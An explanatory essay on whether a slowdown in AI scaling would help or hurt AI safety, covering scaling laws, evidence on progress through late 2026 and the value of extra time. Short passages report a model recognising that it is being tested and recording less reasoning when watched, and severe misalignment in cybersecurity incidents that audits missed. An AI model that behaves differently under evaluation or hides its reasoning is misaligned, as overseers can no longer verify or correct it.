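# Whether a Slowdown or Breakdown of AI Scaling Would Be Good or Bad for AI Safety

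## What scaling means and how it could slow or break

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It accounts for much of the progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and for several years the gains were regular enough for companies to plan around. People who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously disagree about whether it would be good for that regularity to end. A slowdown might give people more time to learn to control powerful systems, but it might also end the steady progress that has let researchers and governments roughly predict what was coming next.

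The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) estimates that slower scaling would delay superintelligent machines from 2027 or 2028 to the mid-2030s. The group, which lobbied the US Congress, wanted legislators to use the extra time. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments against a slowdown. Faster capabilities work now might make progress smoother, which might matter more than having more years. It might also force progress to slow later. Safety research might go best just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study systems similar to them.

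Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether scaling is slowing, what would happen if it did, and whether those consequences would be good. An analyst can be confident that progress is slowing without knowing whether safety researchers will use the time, and the belief that a slowdown would be dangerous is no reason to doubt that one is under way. The word "slowdown" also covers several different events, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how scaling works.

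### From money to compute

Three steps connect spending on AI to what AI can do. Developers spend money on compute, or computing power, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). More compute lowers the error a model makes in training. A model with lower error is usually, but not always, better at useful tasks.

Developers spend compute at several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model reads text and guesses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. Much of post-training, the next stage, is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Inference is running the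 finished model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and extra inference compute to giving that employee more time on the job.

Larger expansions of compute take longer to complete. According to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, a company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between plan and product. On Epoch AI's 2025 figures, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. That pace would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030,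 but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Investors also prefer to see the returns from one round of spending before funding the next, so each delay postpones the evidence that would justify further spending.

### From compute to error

Researchers measure a language model's error by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. They call the measure loss, and lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that a simple curve fitted the results:

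L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.050

L is the loss, in nats (units of information) per token. C is training compute, assuming the developer divides it optimally between a larger model and more data. C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how software splits it into tokens. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. This relation is a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

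The exponent is only 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). A model with a loss of 3 nats typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute raises that to about 7%, and a million times raises it to about 22%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. With Kaplan's exponent, each step would have cut the loss by about a fifth.

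This is a historical fit to one collection of web text and to models that are tiny by present standards. The formula also lets error fall all the way to zero, which cannot happen, because even a perfect reader cannot always predict the next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

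N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from over 400 models. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the formula shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

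That revision shows that a predicted breakdown can come largely from the way people are training models. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations contradicted each other at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe added data too slowly to reach the error they predicted. They concluded that the law must fail at or before that point. GPT-4 used more than twenty times as much compute, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in Forethought's figures. Under the Chinchilla recipe, data grows with the square root of compute. Kaplan's exponent for data then gives an error that falls almost as fast as his exponent for compute predicts, so most of the contradiction goes away.

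Extrapolation is still risky. In a test reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute training runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula had described the full data set well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

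Returns therefore diminish even when scaling laws hold. Forethought calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling". A developer who spends ten times more and sees a modest gain may be getting exactly what the scaling law predicts, and if investors stop paying at that point, the law has not failed. The Center for AI Policy made this point in 2024 in response to press reports that scaling had hit a wall. The reports left out the resources that had gone into the disappointing models, so outsiders could not compare the results with the predictions. Revenue may also grow much faster than accuracy if a slightly better model can do a job that its predecessor could not.

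Better algorithms increase effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware. Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these increased effective compute about twelvefold a year. Algorithmic improvements mostly lower the constant in front of the scaling curve without changing its slope.

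### From error to ability

Developers want lower loss because they expect it to improve performance on useful tasks, but this last link is the least reliable of the three. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse, or stayed flat and then jumped.

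Although those results show that performance on a single task is hard to forecast, loss may still be a good guide overall. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability, even across changes of architecture and scale, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. But developers often change their data, so this condition matters in practice.

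### Five ways the pattern could change

*Compute grows more slowly while the law holds.* Each model's error still matches the scaling law's prediction, but each increase in compute takes longer to arrive. If compute quadruples each year, Kaplan's exponent gives a 7% cut in error annually; if it only doubles, the cut is a little over 3%. Shortages of chips, power, capital or patience can all cause this slowdown. Compute growth can also slow because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. The sign of this slowdown would be a falling growth rate in the FLOP of the largest training runs, with no new gap between predicted and measured error.

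*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how this case would affect the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Slower compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. Because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper's model treats their growth rates as proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the date at which a model completes month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033.

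Those calendar dates rest on a doubling time of seven months, which later measurements have shortened, so the proportionality is the more durable result. The evidence for it is moderate. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope relating compute to horizon fitted well, with some levelling off at the top. The model depends most on its assumption about experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer applies if AI systems can do enough of the research to make up for scarce compute.

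*Good data runs out.* The term B / D^b in the Chinchilla formula then stops shrinking, and a larger model only brings the error closer to E + B / D^b. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would be training on as much text as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. It also named ways around the shortage, including model-generated text, transfer from fields with plentiful data, and methods that learn more from each example. If data is the limit, error will level off as models grow on the same text and fall again when developers add new text.

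*Error keeps falling but useful ability stops improving.* Loss would keep falling as expected, but time horizons and scores on practical tasks that developers had not trained for would flatten. Establishing this would require a stall across many unrelated tasks, including some hard enough that leading models still have room to improve. Irregular results on single tasks, like those Lourie and colleagues describe, would not be enough.

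*Growth moves to another input.* Developers who get less from pretraining can put their compute into reinforcement learning or inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that something like this happened after GPT-4. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, used about ten times the compute and by his account disappointed the company, and the industry turned to models that reason at length before they answer. He added that not everyone agrees with this interpretation. The shift changes a company's costs, because it pays for pretraining once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Two signs of the shift would be that pretraining takes a shrinking share of total compute and that the best results appear only when a model uses a lot of compute on each task.

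Reinforcement learning may be limited in how far it can carry the growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, points to signs that current methods mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, the limits of pretraining would also limit reinforcement learning.

*The relation breaks upward and ability jumps.* A scaling curve can also fail because ability rises faster than it predicts, though people rarely mean this when they speak of scaling breaking down. Forethought reasons that present methods are inefficient compared with a human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text. It argues that this suggests better methods exist, and that someone who found one could apply it at once in data centres that companies have already built. The sign would be a change in the curve's slope. Ordinary algorithmic progress looks different. For example,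 *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that saves compute, where the standard method needs up to 1.4 times as much to reach the same loss. Raising the curve's exponent from 0.05 to 0.10, by contrast, would reduce the increase in compute needed to halve the error from about a millionfold to about a thousandfold.

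A model's abilities can also jump while its prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that steady improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in what models can do. The sign of such a jump is a task on which one generation of models performs at chance and the next performs well.

Several of these changes may happen together. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding for compute will fall behind and natural text will run out at about the same time, near the end of the decade. Almost any of these changes could explain a single disappointing model, so an outsider would need to know the model's compute, data, loss and scores on a broad set of tasks to tell which had occurred.

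### Technical slowdown and imposed pause

All five cases arise from the methods or their inputs, so any slowdown they cause is a technical slowdown. An imposed pause is a halt or cap on development that a government sets by law or that developers or states set by agreement. A slowdown caused by investors holding back because returns look uncertain counts as technical, since capital is an input and their motive is unrelated to safety.

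Much of the literature on slowing AI concerns deliberate restraint. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a policy that "artificially restricts training compute" would lead to rapid progress later. It concludes that this would happen if and only if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been and either the policy ends suddenly or developers evade it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from scenarios in which humanity dies or loses power unless people deliberately hold development back to give safety researchers more time. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects the argument that developers should hurry to keep unused computing power from piling up.

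Their conclusions apply only partly to a technical slowdown. During a pause, the scaling law still holds and developers know that more compute would produce a better model, so lifting the pause could release a burst of progress on a date that everyone knows in advance. When power or capital is short, laboratories already use what they can get, so they have little in reserve for a later burst. When data runs out or ability stalls, unused chips may well accumulate, but putting them to use would require a discovery, which no authority can schedule.

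A pause is also reversible, unlike a technical slowdown. Some people object to pausing because safety research may need more advanced models. The debate in *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* includes the reply that, if that proved true, people could lift the pause and let capabilities grow slowly. However, a technical slowdown constrains even developers who would have ignored a treaty, and it doesn't require inspectors.

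## Evidence on whether scaling is slowing

### The disappointments of 2024

In November 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collects these accounts, most of which came from unnamed employees. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's new version of Gemini was improving more slowly than its developers expected. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed worse than the company expected for a model of its size and cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

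One explanation was a shortage of data. Developers were struggling to find good web text they had not already used, and OpenAI employees said that adding model-generated text had made Orion too similar to earlier models. If they were right, this was an early case of good data running out, and evidence against training on model-generated text, one of the remedies Villalobos and colleagues had suggested.

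Executives disagreed in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw no sign of levelling off, though he said it could happen at any time. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "There is no wall." All of them had money at stake. Sutskever's new company had far less funding than its rivals and would benefit if funding mattered less, while Amodei and Altman needed investors to expect further gains.

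Outsiders did not know at the time how much compute these models had used. Later information makes Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, look less like evidence that the scaling law had broken down. If compute increased tenfold, as Ord reports, compared with about 70-fold for GPT-4, Kaplan's law predicts an improvement slightly more than half as large as the previous one. This is consistent with the employees' description of a smaller jump than last time. Determining whether Orion also fell short of the prediction would require its measured loss, which OpenAI has not published.

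In *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, pointed out that pretraining is only one stage of development and that post-training and longer reasoning were still producing gains. CFG also expected the shift to these methods to make the pace of progress harder to predict.

GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, supported CFG's argument. Epoch AI found that the model, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was more capable. This is good evidence that growth had moved to another input, at least at OpenAI. We can infer little from it about what a still larger pretraining run would have achieved, because that would require a model trained with more compute.

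### How far reinforcement learning can carry progress

In October 2025 Ord estimated how much ability developers gained from the compute they put into reinforcement learning. His main data are two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Both show o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising by a roughly constant amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. The extra compute goes into reinforcement learning in one graph and inference in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell from the spacing that each axis spans about a hundredfold increase.

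Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take 10,000 times the compute. Multiplying reinforcement learning by R raises the score as much as multiplying inference by √R, so ten times the training helps about as much as three times the reasoning per question.

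Ord checked this ratio against later models. In a graph from the launch of o3, o1's successor, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold, close to what the ratio predicts. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, although OpenAI has not said how much it used for GPT-5.

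The comparison with pretraining is much less favourable. Ord treats each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 as roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Estimates by the researcher Andy Jones and by Epoch AI suggest that matching such a step through inference takes about a thousandfold increase. If √R has to equal 1,000, then R is a million. Ord attributes this to how little reinforcement learning gives a model to learn from. In pretraining the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single grade. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

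Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute because they used so little of it. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or about 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add little to total training compute, after which most further gains from compute would have to come from inference.

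The slopes in Ord's estimate come mainly from one company's results on one kind of mathematics test, and he acknowledges that he can't verify the trend at other companies, which keep their training curves private. His ratio also describes the training methods of 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms or better practice tasks could make each unit of reinforcement learning more effective, as better algorithms have done for pretraining.

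CFG had also described how the two inputs could reinforce each other. A model that reasons for longer reaches more correct answers, which produces more successful examples for reinforcement learning, and it can better check other AI-generated work. Assessing the inputs separately could therefore understate what training contributes. Ord partly allows for this, since he credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to use long reasoning.

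If his analysis is right, reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining as a long-run source of growth in ability. Models could still have improved in 2026, though, because developers could use more compute for inference, return to larger pretraining runs or improve their methods.

### Capability measures through 2026

AI models kept improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The best model's score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August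 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the disappointments of 2024 had marked the start of a general slowdown, these rates should have fallen.

The index's scale is arbitrary. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 14 points a year means nearly three doublings, or one about every four months.

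The time horizons come from METR, a research group that tests how well AI systems work on their own. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5's was about three and a half hours. By early 2026, METR's estimates had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but in January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months.

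By then, METR's test set had few tasks hard enough to measure the best models, and METR considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the newsletter Understanding AI points out that this made it hard to tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. A slowdown would be just as hard to detect, because METR's current tasks could not reliably show whether the next model's true horizon was 20 hours or 60.

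Other benchmarks have the same problem. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that technical progress is outpacing many of the evaluations meant to track it. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026).

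That rise probably overstates the improvement. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model with a nearly perfect score on such a benchmark may be remembering some of the answers. Progress is also uneven. The Decoder notes that a leading model reads analogue clocks correctly only about half the time.

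These measures are most useful for testing whether useful ability has stopped improving while prediction error keeps falling. Judging by benchmarks, that had not happened by September 2026. The measures are much less useful for explaining why ability rose, because developers were changing their data, algorithms, training compute and inference at the same time. Naam describes a disagreement about why Anthropic's internal index began rising faster after October 2025. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

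### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark gains may not carry over to ordinary work. When Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised this problem, the best systems could do roughly hour-long test tasks half the time, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that recent techniques work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. He also objects to extending METR's curve indefinitely, since few things keep doubling. His objection is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that growth has already slowed.

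By late 2026, OpenAI and Google had each reported how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own work, which allows a more direct test. Naam calculates that the agents reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons estimated from the capability index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer than Naam's figures.

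METR had expected some difference because it times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist in the relevant field might need as little as a tenth of that time. Naam's gaps are three or four times as large as this alone could explain. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if METR's trend had continued.

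This is the best evidence so far that useful ability is growing more slowly than benchmarks imply. But most of it concerns how capable the agents are at one moment, which can't show whether their improvement is slowing. The comparison of growth rates covers only four months at one company.

OpenAI's own figures suggest faster improvement at lower success rates. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at a success rate of about one in four more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, though the figures are not enough to confirm a doubling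 every four months. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the gain may not reflect better models.

Time horizons can grow slowly at 80% success and faster at 25%, because some failures have little to do with a task's length. OpenAI reports 79% success when agents monitor training runs but only 25% when they write code for the systems that run finished models. If agents fail a fifth of even their shortest tasks, their 80% horizon stays close to zero no matter how much they improve on long ones. The 80% horizon therefore mainly measures reliability, and lower thresholds better show whether agents are starting to manage harder work.

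The difference affects how to read companies' claims. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later OpenAI's data showed agents failing about two-thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, points to older evidence on growth rates in METR's original paper, which rated the test tasks by how messy they were. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests that AI performance on real work would lag behind benchmark performance by a roughly constant delay. But even the messiest tasks were tidier than original research, so Naam's finding of a widening gap could still hold for the work AI companies care about most.

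### Limits on data, chips and power

A shortage of inputs could slow progress even if the methods keep working. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its November 2026 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, the panel concluded that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on data and compute, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference (summarized in Smith 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

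Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The study's panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

Constantin's headline is stronger than the panel's overall view. The panel also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects equally large surprises in the next five if that pace continues. The panel therefore supports two of the five cases, a data shortage and a move to other inputs, but does not claim that AI ability has stopped improving. A review of five years is also poorly suited to detecting a change in the most recent year.

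Compute supply was still growing quickly in the latest figures. Stanford HAI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also notes that the industry relies on a single chip foundry. No one could quickly relieve a shortage there, because new chip factories take years to build. Memory chips could cause a similar delay, since AI processors need large amounts of specialised memory and its makers also have to build factories.

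Scaling is also limited by power and permission to build. Constantin reports that AI infrastructure is straining energy supplies, and that in November 2026 US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Developers refused in one place may build elsewhere, but changing sites still delays them.

Several forecasts place the start of a slowdown around 2027. Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from that year. One reason to expect a slowdown then is the limit on the length of training runs, which Epoch AI also expects around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, the yearly growth in training compute would fall from about fourfold to about 2.9-fold unless developers added hardware faster.

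The effect would be noticeable but modest. With Kaplan's exponent, error would fall by about 5% a year instead of about 7%. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon's growth rate would drop by about a quarter, so a four-month doubling time would lengthen to a little over five months. If training runs grew only as fast as OpenAI's projected stock of compute, at 2.2-fold a year, the doubling time would be about seven months. Progress would then only return to its pace between 2019 and 2025, which few people considered slow at the time.

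All of this assumes that money continues to arrive and that AI systems don't do enough of the research to offset scarcer compute.

### What can be said in late 2026

Strong evidence shows that progress on benchmarks had not slowed by September 2026. The capability index shows this across many different tests, and the trend has continued for two years since the first reports that scaling had hit a wall. There is also good evidence, though mostly from OpenAI, that growth has moved from pretraining towards reinforcement learning and inference.

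It is much harder to tell whether the pretraining scaling law itself has failed, because developers generally don't publish the compute and loss of their large runs. The 2024 reports include neither figure, and the release of better models since then hasn't revealed them. A data shortage in the same period is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mainly employees' accounts and expert judgement.

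Compute growth is more likely than not to slow from 2027, because training runs will reach their length limit even if chips, power and money remain plentiful. The slowdown may not be obvious at first, since better algorithms could mask it in the capability index. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons would also leave a gap in the public record that looks much like a technical slowdown. Because models are near the ceiling of METR's tasks, their monthly success rates on companies' own research may become one of the more useful signs, provided the companies keep publishing them and hold the mix of tasks steady.

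## How slower progress could buy time for safety

The simplest reason to welcome a slowdown in AI progress is that safety work takes time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, treats AI development as a series of stages. At each stage, developers have to learn how to make the next generation of models safe before they build it. A slowdown would give them more time at each stage. How much this helps depends on how people use the extra time, when it comes, and what downsides the delay has.

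### What the extra time would be for

More money and people can speed up some safety work, but much of it has to be done in order. For example, in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, researchers train a model, find out how it misbehaves, form a theory of the cause, change the training and test the model again. Different teams can test different theories at the same time, but each round of work depends on the results of the previous one.

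Testing takes time partly because developers often learn what to test for only after something has gone wrong. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. If new models arrive more slowly, developers can apply more of these lessons to each one.

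Other testing problems need new methods. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Running the same tests more often would not have settled the question.

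Security, law and everyday life also take time to adapt. A software company can write a fix in a day, but its customers may take months to install it. Carlsmith wants developers to make safety cases at least as detailed as those that regulators require for nuclear power and commercial flight, and a neutral body to decide whether they may proceed. A government would have to write the standards, pass the law and find qualified staff before such a system could work. Workers need time to retrain, and a student who starts a three-year degree has to guess what jobs will exist when it ends.

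Some plans need far more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think alignment is too hard for today's humans, want to use a halt to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Running accurate copies of human brains on computers might be quicker with AI help, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

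Technical limits might not provide nearly that much time. The Center for AI Policy forecast a slip to the mid-2030s, which it called "delay, not cancellation". It still expected AI systems able to do first-rate machine learning research to arrive and then speed up their own development. Even that delay would require progress to run at less than a third of the expected pace, because the wait from November 2024, when the group was writing, would grow from about three years to about ten. The limit on the length of training runs would reduce the growth rate of time horizons by only about a quarter, which would turn a three-year wait into a four-year one.

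One extra year could still matter a great deal if it came at the right time.

### Why some years are worth more than others

Many safety researchers think that time becomes more valuable as dangerous systems get closer. Researchers can then study models much like the ones they are worried about, instead of guessing how those models will behave. Governments have stronger evidence to act on, and a developer has more reason to accept the sacrifices needed to make a particular system safe. Writers on AI strategy sometimes call this period "crunch time".

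The total delay is therefore a poor measure of a slowdown's value. If progress slows now and later partly catches up, dangerous systems arrive later than they otherwise would, but the world moves through the last stages before them more quickly. This gives researchers more time with current models but less time with later ones, which are more informative.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that safety researchers should not advance AI capabilities without overwhelming evidence that doing so would help. A commenter on the post, defending a view of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. In the commenter's example, making AI look a year more advanced might bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and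 the training of new researchers can't all speed up to match. The world would lose a year now and regain half a year later. If later time is worth twice as much, the gain would offset the loss.

For a slowdown the signs are reversed. Suppose that it adds one year now, that a share *s* of that year is lost again later, and that a later year is worth *w* times as much as a present one. The net gain, measured in present years, is

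1 − s × w

A slowdown therefore helps when *s* is smaller than 1/*w*. With the commenter's figures, *s* is one half and *w* is 2, so the gain is zero, even though dangerous systems arrive six months later than they would have. Other values give these results:

| Share of the year lost later | Later year worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much | Worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
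| None | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A quarter | +0.75 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Half | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| All | 0 | −1 | −3 | −9 |

The commenter guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though the average gap was smaller. If later work is worth ten times as much, a slowdown that adds a year now does harm if catching up later removes more than a tenth of that year. People who value the final years that highly therefore need to be confident that little catching up will follow before they conclude that a slowdown helps.

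If chips or power are short, only a small share of the time gained from slower progress should be lost. The share could be much larger if unused chips pile up while developers look for a better method.

The evidence on catching up is thin. In the same discussion, a contributor from AI Impacts described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, which found no sign that a large advance made later progress slower. If a slow period likewise does not make later progress faster, *s* is close to zero and most slowdowns are worth having. But the contributor called the work very preliminary, with a small data set and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends also kept growing exponentially, so they may be a poor guide to a technology running into limits.

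The table also assumes that the extra year comes early. If the slowdown happens when dangerous systems are close, it lengthens the valuable period, so an extra year is worth *w* present years and later catching up can cancel less of it.

So it matters whether that period has begun, and there is no agreed test. In 2023, people concerned about AI risk disagreed about whether it had. The commenter thought that faster progress had probably turned from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, but thought it fairly likely that hindsight would put the change later. The case that the period has begun is much stronger in late 2026. 80,000 Hours notes that Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use, and developers can now study how models misbehave outside the laboratory. A slowdown from 2027 would therefore come at a better time than one in 2023 would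 have.

### How a technical slowdown compares with a pause

If one developer pauses alone, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead, but the gap might grow by several months if a competitor's AI could do all of that competitor's research. A careful developer with a lead can use it for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until the lead runs out.

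Countries have a similar problem. Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if you expect the rival to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if you expect the rival to hold back. Both countries might then prefer to hold back, as long as each trusted the other to do the same. A limit that neither could get past would slow both even if they didn't trust each other.

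Shortages of chips, power, capital or data affect some developers more than others, so they may slow a careful company more than a careless one. That could be worse than no slowdown, because the careless company might be the first to build a dangerous system.

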